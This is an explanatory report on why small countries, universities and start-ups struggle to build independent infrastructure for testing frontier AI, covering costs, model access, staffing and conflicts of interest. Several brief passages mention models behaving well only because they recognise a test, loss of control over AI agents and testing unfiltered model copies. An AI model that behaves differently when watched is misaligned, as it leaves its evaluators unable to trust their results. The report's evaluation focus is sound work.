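# Why small countries, start-ups and research institutions struggle to build independent AI safety infrastructure

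## What does independent testing of an AI system require?

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models and systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and what risks they pose. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Governments, insurers and customers use them to judge whether the developer's claims are accurate. The stakes are highest when testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available or in development at a given time. A few companies build these models and are usually the first to test them.

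Outside testers are supposed to be a check on AI companies. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document promising, among other voluntary steps, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Few organisations could do this work, because it requires computing power, access to the model, skilled people, test materials and sustained funding. The companies under test and institutions in a few rich countries control most of these resources. Small countries, universities, non-profits and start-ups have to get what they lack from others, who may have an interest in the result.

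### One test from start to finish

Suppose a public body in Kenya wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal run a phishing scam in Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international exercise in 2025.

The staff begin by choosing which risk to test for, which is hard because they can't test for everything. INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited means to work out first whose decision the result will inform and which findings would change it (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute). Here the decision might be whether to warn banks before the model's public release.

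The testers then write tasks, each with a situation, an instruction, some tools and a definition of success. For example, the model might get a mock email account, a list of invented bank customers and a request to obtain their passwords. A standard set of such multi-step tasks is called an agent benchmark. Some tasks have to stay secret, because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability they are meant to test. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks it has shared.

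The staff then need access to the model. They may be able to buy ordinary access once it is on sale, but any warning they give then comes late. Testing a model before its release (pre-deployment testing) requires the developer's consent, as does testing an unusual version. SecureBio, for example, asks developers for copies without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

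The team runs every task many times, because a model given the same instruction twice may do different things. If the model completes the scam in 5% of attempts, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Twenty independent runs will still miss it about 36% of the time, and it takes around sixty to bring that down to 5%. The team also has to vary the prompts, tools and settings, which evaluators call elicitation. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the testers set up the model badly.

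The team then scores the results. A simple rule can check whether the phishing email was sent, but judging whether it would fool anyone takes human readers or, more cheaply, a second AI model. Adan and colleagues report that automated judges in the 2025 exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan team would need Kiswahili speakers to check the judge's work.

Finally, the team publishes its results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends stating why the evaluators built the test, which risk it addresses and in which contexts the results apply. Evaluators should withhold some details, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove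 unfavourable findings.

Even a careful test may reveal little about other settings or later versions of a system. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from results about settings other than the ones tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The Kenyan body would therefore soon have to repeat its tests.

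### What the test consumes

The Kenyan team's evaluation infrastructure is everything it relied on: compute, model access, staff, datasets, software, funding, and the agreements that keep these available.

Compute means specialised chips and the time to run them. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator pays for use or relies on provider credits, which are free or discounted use granted by the company selling it. When the evaluator runs the model itself, it needs the hardware. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end chips for one speech-recognition study, according to Adan and colleagues, while long agent tests on frontier models can use far more. An evaluator short of compute can usually still run some tests, but it can't repeat them enough or follow up strange results, so it misses rare failures.

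What evaluators can test depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to check whether the model writes a phishing email when asked. With white-box access, they can also inspect or modify the model's internal workings. They could then retrain the model to weaken its refusals, or look inside it for signs that it behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group commenting on draft EU rules, argues that some systemic risks can't be found through a developer's public interface alone and that evaluators need the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers of open-weight models publish those numbers, so anyone with enough hardware has white-box access. Developers of closed models decide who gets that access. None of the twelve African projects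 that Adan and colleagues examined documents access to a closed model's internals or to a pre-release version.

One of the twelve cases suggests that independent testing requires specialist staff and institutional backing as well as hardware. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a Barcelona-led study that ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Plenty of institutions could have bought the card, but the African sites lacked the staff and backing to design and analyse the study, so they provided images for somebody else's evaluation.

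Flaws in a dataset are easy to miss because the test still produces a score. AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, adapted many of its tasks from English. A low score on one of these tasks may reflect a weak model or a poor adaptation, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

Funding has to last because models keep changing. IrokoBench, another African-language benchmark, relied on computing from five short-term sources, each requiring a separate application. This support was enough to build the benchmark but did not secure the means to run it on later models.

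### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams have the fullest access to a model and can test it during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a supplement to this work that may confirm the developer's findings, bring an independent method or supply missing expertise. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and developers that give assessors more access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

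AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI. Some have other names, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Ten governments and blocs cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network has published three joint testing exercises and, in July 2026, its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators. Most members host no frontier developer. Middle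 powers are those among them that still have enough market size or influence to affect how models are used.

Among the non-profits, METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and SecureBio covers biology. Universities build many of the public benchmarks, including Stanford's well-known HELM. Start-ups sell testing or the tools for it, and some work inside the developers. Goodfire, for example, became an "embedded" assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take payment from the companies they evaluate or sell them services.

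### When an evaluation counts as independent

An evaluation is independent when the people doing it can choose their methods, run and repeat the tests, and publish the results without approval from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. Being outside the company is therefore not enough. Adan and colleagues argue that independence requires freedom of judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, and continuity over time. It is easy to find evaluators that have one of these but lack another.

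Researchers at Qhala, in Kenya, were completely free to form their own judgement when they criticised HealthBench, a benchmark for medical AI. However, they ran no models and would need infrastructure that others control to carry out the alternative they proposed. By contrast, the EU's AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed in the Network's 2025 agent exercise. With a grant, Sunbird could both design and run its study, but it documents no computing beyond that project. Kenya's AI safety institute has some continuity, with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but the public record shows no dedicated compute.

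METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied the access and free usage that much of its work depends on. It can independently assess a closed model only while the developer gives it access. It tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese open-weight models, without any company's involvement.

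Two terms help to sort such cases. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, how to score it and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access on which the evaluation runs. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the funded period, but provider credits as only partly its own, because the provider may be able to withdraw them at will. That seems right about control of the resource. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many leading evaluators have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move between the two. The grant that lets an evaluator keep testing against a developer's wishes may come from someone who owns shares in that developer.

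### AEF-1, a minimum standard

The nearest thing the field has to an agreed floor is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, METR and SecureBio among them; Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs it. The standard comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Its main conditions are roughly these:

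- The evaluator has enough access to the model, at minimum the freedom to send it open-ended queries and ideally a view of its internals.
- There is enough compute for exploratory and repeated testing, and enough time.
- The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, pay does not depend on the findings, and the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest.
- The evaluator decides the scope and methods and how to present the results.
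- Reports describe methods and results openly, with exceptions for sensitive information.

AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have drawn the sharpest criticism. Its checklist asks whether staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed this itself. The standard also bars control by the developer under test but does not expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If it still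 holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it when assessing OpenAI but would not rule out the assessment on that ground alone.

Both gaps look fixable with a few lines of text. The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more when evaluators work inside AI companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says these evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with those companies.

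Fear of losing future access is harder to solve. An evaluator that hopes to be invited to test a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, and no checklist can remove that incentive. Contracts help a little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights in advance so that a developer is less able to restrict them during a review, but such an agreement does not necessarily cover the next review.

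AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time and is useful only when the evaluator already has access worth assessing, so it has little to offer a university or small state that never gets that access. Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations with African evaluators against the standard and found none that documented all of its conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two that came closest were Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti, a South African university project that used its own hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteer annotators. Both were limited by money rather than by a provider's terms.

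## How much does it cost to test a frontier model properly?

On fairly ordinary assumptions, running ten standard agent benchmarks on a dozen new frontier models would cost about $1.3 million a year in computing charges, excluding staff. This figure is rough because the prices behind it come from models that are now a year or more old and vary enormously from one test to the next.

### What one pass through a benchmark costs

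The most detailed public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that tests models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, using nine models, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per attempt. Running a model once through every task in a benchmark cost an average of $13 for ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) and more than $450 for Online Mind2Web (tasks on websites). The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the test to cost about $20,000.

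Much of the variation in testing costs comes from what developers charge. They bill by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read, compared with $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, collected the prices of AI evaluations in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), published by Hugging Face. One pass through GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, cost as much as $2,829. PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, cost about $9,500. The original paper, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gives similar figures. It estimates $400 per paper to run OpenAI's o1 for 12 hours and $66 for an AI judge to grade the attempt, which comes to $9,320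 for all 20 papers before chip rental.

The same tasks can also cost very different amounts depending on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries. Hugging Face attributes a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks to the choice of scaffold, citing a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups by the evaluation project Exgentic. Kapoor and colleagues found a ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web, between $171 for GPT-5 with one scaffold and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with another, but the gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone because the models also differed.

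More expensive set-ups often score no higher. In one comparison, a $1,577 set-up scored 40% and a $171 set-up scored 42%. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. But evaluators can't simply pick the cheapest scaffold, because a weak one may lead them to underestimate what the model can do.

### Which tests can be shortened

Asking fewer questions can make question-and-answer benchmarks much cheaper with little loss of accuracy. Running 30 models through Stanford's HELM benchmark cost roughly $100,000 in 2022. According to Hugging Face, later researchers found that a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the computing would have been enough to rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team cut MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

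This is possible because most questions are so easy or so hard for nearly every model that they do little to separate good models from bad ones. In the simplest version of item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, the information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting the question right. This is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when success or failure is certain. Testers who know how earlier models did can therefore keep the informative questions and drop the rest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models. On several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to recover the full score, provided the testers picked each question based on the answers so far, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

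Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands, a single task can take many steps, and the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, a reduction of about 1.8 to 3.3 times (Hugging Face gives 2 to 3.5). The agents' rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Their actual scores were harder to predict, and the best methods explained 90% of the variation in the easiest trial but 54% in the hardest.

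That is a serious drawback for safety work. A government deciding whether to warn banks about a model needs to know how often the scam succeeds, and the model's rank doesn't help much with that. The 30–70% rule also discards tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed, and a dangerous new ability would show up first in those tasks.

Tests that involve training models can hardly be shortened, because each result takes hours of chip time and dropping some results changes what the test covers. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics and biology simulations, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400. In MLE-Bench, an agent spends 24 hours on each of 75 data-science competitions, which costs about $5,500. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, which checks the model's code without running it and costs about $4,200. Starace and colleagues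 found that o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48).

Newer research has found ways to cut the cost of agent benchmarks. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika et al., 2026) predicted the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks from a small set of cheap questions, with an average error under four percentage points and at less than 1% of the cost. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) came within three to four points of the full scores on two benchmarks, one of which has 500 tasks, by running about 20 well-chosen tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) kept all the tasks but stopped each run once its outcome looked settled, which saved 13–26% of the steps.

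These savings are large, and an evaluator using a popular public benchmark should probably use these methods. But all three depend on results from earlier systems on the same benchmark. A Kenyan team that has just written secret phishing tasks in Kiswahili has no such results. Predictions based on past models are also least reliable for a model that behaves differently from them, and finding such a model is one of the main reasons to test.

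### Why one pass is not enough

Most of these prices cover a single run of each task, and a single run can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the same model twice on the same 15 customer-service tasks, with the same scaffold and the model's randomness setting at zero. The model scored 73% the first time and 87% the second.

Repeated runs also show whether a model can do a task reliably. On τ-bench, another customer-service test, Hugging Face reports that performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 2% of tasks. So it could do some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, and a single run would not have shown which were which.

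Running every task eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. It takes about sixty runs of a task to be fairly sure of catching a failure that occurs 5% of the time, so an evaluator worried about rare failures has to pick a few tasks and repeat those more often.

More runs of the same kind can't remove every source of error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's results to work out which extra testing would help most. It measured how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even infinitely many more tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.10. The bigger problem was that HAL tried only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and a model that does well with one scaffold may do badly with another.

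Hardy and colleagues also found a much cheaper way to rank models across different kinds of work. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give reasonably reliable rankings for about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the whole set. As with Ndzomga's shortcut, the saving applies only to rankings, because scores were substantially less reliable on every benchmark. An evaluator that wants to know how capable one model is may have to pay for a second or third scaffold, and each one multiplies the bill again.

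### A budget for one year

Suppose an evaluator tests twelve new models a year, running each benchmark eight times per model. Dividing HAL's $40,000 among its nine models gives about $4,400 to run one model once through all nine benchmarks. Eight runs cost about $36,000 per model, or about $430,000 for twelve models. Running PaperBench on the same terms adds $910,000.

| | One pass, one model | Eight passes | Twelve models a year |
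|---|---|---|---|
| HAL's nine benchmarks | $4,400 | $36,000 | $430,000 |
| PaperBench | $9,500 | $76,000 | $910,000 |
| Total | $14,000 | $112,000 | $1.34 million |

The budget assumes that the evaluator pays list prices, receives no provider credits, repeats every task in full and never throws away a botched pass. It allows for little variation in scaffolds. Twelve is a guess at how many releases matter in a year, and an evaluator that followed every variant from every leading developer would need more. The prices are also old. HAL used September 2025 prices for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the PaperBench estimate is for a version of o1 from December 2024.

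The $4,400 is also an average over cheap and expensive models. Ndzomga lists the cost of a pass for seven of HAL's nine benchmarks. The median costs add up to about $790 and the highest to about $7,600. Eight passes for each of twelve models would therefore cost between $76,000 and $730,000 a year. The cost of testing frontier models will usually fall in the upper half of this range, because the most capable models tend to be among the expensive ones.

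Somewhat newer prices do not undermine the estimate. Shi and colleagues list the June 2026 cost of running three leading models on five benchmarks, two of which overlap with HAL's. The totals ranged from about $2,700 to $5,700 per model, or roughly $260,000 to $550,000 a year under the budget's assumptions. Costs still varied greatly by model. With the same scaffold, one pass through GAIA cost $122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $1,305 for Anthropic's model.

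An evaluator could spend much less by accepting a weaker or narrower test. Replacing PaperBench with Code-Dev, which is weaker, would save about $500,000 a year. Testing for only one kind of risk would cost even less. *SecProbe* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark of 353 tasks, estimates that one pass with nine models and two scaffolds costs about $5,000, or around $280 for each combination. At that rate, testing twelve models eight times each would cost under $30,000, which many universities could afford even if they could never afford the full budget.

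### Experts, human baselines and staff

Computing charges are the easiest part of the cost to add up, but testing also takes staff time. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. Mistakes can also be expensive. After a costly round of testing, the team discovered that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself and had to discard those results.

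Difficult tests need experts to write them, and often to take them. The PaperBench team spent several weeks per paper agreeing on a marking scheme with one of the paper's authors. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the team built the $66 AI judge, which is a reasonable substitute for an expert but less accurate.

A score also means little without a human baseline, which measures how well skilled people do on the same tasks. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a machine-learning PhD or were studying for one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours of work, against 27% for o1. METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or about 570 hours at most.

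People who can do this are in short supply. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) analysed data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. They earned on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the scarcest credentials, working on the hardest tasks, earned 35–50% more. If an engineer normally makes $100 an hour, a baseline of 570 hours at the higher rates would cost around $80,000. The $100 is illustrative and the premium comes from a single company, but a baseline for each new benchmark is clearly not a trivial expense. An evaluator can reuse each baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy.

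A permanent team of five, at an assumed $150,000 each including overheads, would add $750,000 a year, though probably less in Nairobi and more in San Francisco. With computing and one human baseline, the total comes to about $2.2 million. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, by Cottier, similarly estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

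### Will falling AI prices solve the problem?

Any given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, but that doesn't mean evaluators only have to wait. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given level falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens of output in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

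Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, also find that prices fell by a factor of 5–10 a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Cottier gives a far wider range, from 9 to 900. Gundlach and colleagues think that such higher estimates are partly due to measuring the price per token, because recent models use many more tokens to answer the same question.

But an evaluator of frontier models has to test the newest ones, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This cost can rise even as a fixed level of capability gets cheaper. If a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but the best new model uses a hundred times as much of it, the bill goes up tenfold.

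The top of that range may be unreliable, because the samples contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all the models in the data, the average cost of a pass through SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, stayed roughly constant. The June 2026 prices don't suggest a steep rise either, at $1.40 to $1.90 per task on that benchmark compared with a median of $3.26 in HAL's data, although the scaffolds were different.

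An evaluator that keeps using the same benchmark can probably expect its costs to stay flat. But once models can solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark no longer separates them and the evaluator has to move to a harder one. Harder tasks often take longer to run, and a pass through PaperBench costs about ten times as much as one through SWE-bench Verified. Esposito and Zhang argue that harder tasks also become steadily more expensive to write, because fewer people are capable of writing them. They assume this in their economic model and did not measure it, and there is some evidence against it. In *SecProbe*, AI agents built the cybersecurity tasks for about $0.64 each. If that approach works in other fields, writing new tests could become cheap even as running them gets more expensive.

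An evaluator of frontier models should expect costs to stay flat at best, and more likely to rise. Waiting a year wouldn't help as much as the 5–10 times figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers rarely change the price of an existing closed model, although OpenAI did cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. Most of the saving comes from newer models that match the old one for less money, and these may behave differently or have different safeguards. By then, many more people could also afford to use the ability being tested, so the evaluator's warning would come after the risk had spread.

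## Why can a small country not simply fund its own AI safety institute?

A small country could probably afford the five-person evaluator described in the previous section, at about $2.2 million a year. It would struggle to fund anything like Britain's AI Security Institute, whose budget is about forty times as large. But other governments tend to copy the British institute. Germany decided in 2026 to set up its own AI safety institute, and according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the industry group Bitkom wants it to follow the British approach as closely as possible.

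Besides finding the money, a small state has to recruit specialists whom AI companies will pay far more. It may also have only a handful of officials who deal with AI.

### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. Its budget may soon grow, because the government promised the institute another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that were spread over three years, the budget would rise to just over £100 million a year.

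Most of the other bodies for which figures are available have much less.

| Body | Funding | Role |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Tests models before and after release and researches safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $11m in fiscal 2026; $28m requested for 2027 | Tests commercial models, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyses Chinese models |
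| EU AI Office | €46.5m in set-up funding (2024) | Enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50m in set-up funding (2022) | Researches testing, safe design and ways to label AI-made content |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Sits within a government department |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.8m over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9m a year | Monitors and tests AI and advises ministers |

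The American figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two officials at the standards agency that houses CAISI. A letter from members of Congress, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), puts the 2026 figure at $10 million. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the figures for its own institute. The other three come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which lists the funding of the Japanese and French institutes as "unclear". The EU and Singaporean sums were one-off set-up grants, so they are a poor guide to what those bodies spend now.

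Canada's funding averages roughly US$7 million a year and Australia's roughly US$5 million. Britain spends nearly four times as much as the United States, Canada and Australia combined.

The US institute can manage with less money because most leading developers are American. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the institute's then director as saying that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on testing. A small country with $11 million to spend could not count on the same cooperation.

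Australia is a more useful comparison for most governments, since it is rich but hosts no frontier developer. Its institute had only A$3.5 million for its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, and a senator asked why it was getting so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. The responsible minister replied that the investment was substantial and that the institute would get stronger over time. If Australia spent the same share of its economy on its institute as Britain does, the institute would have about A$60 million a year, eight times its actual budget. Australia could therefore afford a much bigger institute but has chosen not to fund one. In a survey of 139 AI safety professionals by the think tank Good Ancestors, reported by Failure First, 77% recommended an operating budget of at least $25 million. If they meant Australian dollars a year,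 that is more than three times what the institute gets, although people in the field have an interest in recommending a high number.

Even with its budget, the British institute has little formal power. It cannot regulate anyone, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Of the bodies in the 2024 comparison, only the EU AI Office had regulatory powers. A small country that copied the British institute would be paying for technical advice and would still need another way to make developers act on it.

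### The same bill for fewer people

Testing a model costs about the same in Port of Spain as in London, because neither the price per token nor the number of runs needed depends on a country's population. Testing is therefore mostly a fixed cost, so it costs more per person in a smaller country.

The table below compares £66 million with the population and economic output of four countries, using rounded estimates. The last column shows how much each government would spend if it spent the same share of economic output on testing as Britain does.

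| | Population | Annual output | £66m per head | £66m as a share of output | Budget at Britain's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $4 trillion | £1 | 0.002% | $88 million |
| Singapore | 6 million | $570 billion | £11 | 0.015% | $13 million |
| Kenya | 55 million | $135 billion | £1.20 | 0.07% | $3 million |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1.4 million | $26 billion | £47 | 0.3% | $0.6 million |

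Cost per head understates the burden on a country like Kenya. Kenya has almost as many people as Britain, so an institute with the same budget as Britain's would cost nearly the same per person, but it would take up about thirty times as large a share of the economy. For Trinidad and Tobago, the share would be about 150 times as large as Britain's.

The last column probably gives the fairest comparison. If each country made the same effort as Britain, Singapore would have slightly more than CAISI gets now. Kenya could pay for the $2.2 million evaluator and have some money left over. Trinidad and Tobago would have less than half of what that evaluator spends on computing alone.

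Trinidad and Tobago could still decide to make a bigger effort. The $2.2 million evaluator would cost each resident about $1.60 a year, which is affordable. But the government would find it harder to justify than Britain would. If a year of testing benefits each resident, for example by lowering the risk of fraud, that benefit must be worth at least $1.60 per person to cover the cost in Trinidad and Tobago, compared with about three cents in Britain.

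This calculation also leaves out the benefit to other countries, which can use a government's results for free once it publishes them. A small state therefore has a good reason to wait and hope that a larger one does the work. If enough small states wait, some useful tests won't happen, particularly those that matter only to small states.

### Competing for staff

The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Besides a salary, the institute offers them the chance to test models before release, work alongside former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and have their findings reach senior people in government. A new institute in a country of 1.4 million could offer little of this at first, so it would probably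 have to pay more than Britain does to attract the same people.

A hundred people on £145,000 would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the British institute's budget, before pensions and senior pay. Many small states could afford a few salaries at that level, but civil service rules may not allow them. Even in Germany, Bitkom is asking the government to pay the new institute's staff outside the normal public-sector pay scales.

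The EU AI Office hired slowly even though it had money. More than 104 days after its launch in 2024, it still had no head of its AI safety unit and no chief scientist, according to the Centre for Future Generations. After 81 days, the British institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs. The Centre suggests that institutes built from scratch, as Britain's was, move faster than those that grow out of an existing body. This comparison covers only the first months of two organisations, but it suggests that how a government hires can matter as much as how much it has to spend.

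Data protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe, according to a former Maldivian minister in GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. Adding a five-person evaluation team would at least double such an authority's technical staff. The team would also be fragile, because if two people resigned it would lose 40% of its staff, perhaps including the only person who knew how to run a particular test.

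### Chips and foreign currency

High-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location data-centre capacity in June 2025, according to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. Lower-middle-income countries had 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Co-location centres rent space to companies for servers that do all kinds of computing, so these figures are only a rough guide to where AI chips are. The chips needed for the largest models are probably even more concentrated.

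A lack of local data centres matters less for testing AI than for building it. Black-box tests run on the developer's servers, so an evaluator in Kigali can use the same service as one in London if the developer sells it in Rwanda. A local data centre becomes important when the evaluator wants to study the internals of a large open-weight model, although it can rent chips in another country for this. Renting abroad isn't an option when the test involves medical records or other data that the government won't send out of the country.

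Renting computing power abroad exposes an evaluator to exchange rates, because the provider will usually want dollars while the evaluator's budget is in local currency. If the currency loses a fifth of its value while a year's tests are being planned, an evaluator that had budgeted for eight runs of every task can pay for only six, which makes the results less reliable. A larger institute could cover the difference from elsewhere in its budget, but a small one may have to drop a model.

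The best-known guide for governments in this position is the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda introduced at the United Nations in September 2024. According to allAfrica, it describes reliable access to high-performance computing as a key building block for AI development, but warns that countries may have to weigh this against heavy resource use and environmental impact. *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, also lists funding, data, expertise and small domestic markets among the difficulties small states face. The Playbook is mostly about adopting AI, so it is weaker evidence about testing. The point about small markets still applies, however, because a national testing team has few local agencies and companies to share its costs.

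### When a few officials cover all of AI

An institute may not be where a small state most needs extra people. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a UN Development Programme report based on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories, found that many of the most important decisions about AI happen outside any AI policy. Procurement offices make them when they choose a supplier, and civil servants make them informally when they start using a tool without clear guidance. Others come with software updates. A ministry might buy an ordinary records system and find a year later that the supplier has added an AI assistant that nobody in government has reviewed.

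A test report from a national institute would do that ministry little good unless somebody there read it before signing the contract. In Trinidad and Tobago, one of the eleven, several institutions share oversight of AI, which UNDP says makes coordination difficult. Participants there saw procurement as a way to control AI without waiting for new laws, because a government can put its requirements into the contract. For instance, it could ask the supplier for test results in the languages its citizens speak and require new results after each major update.

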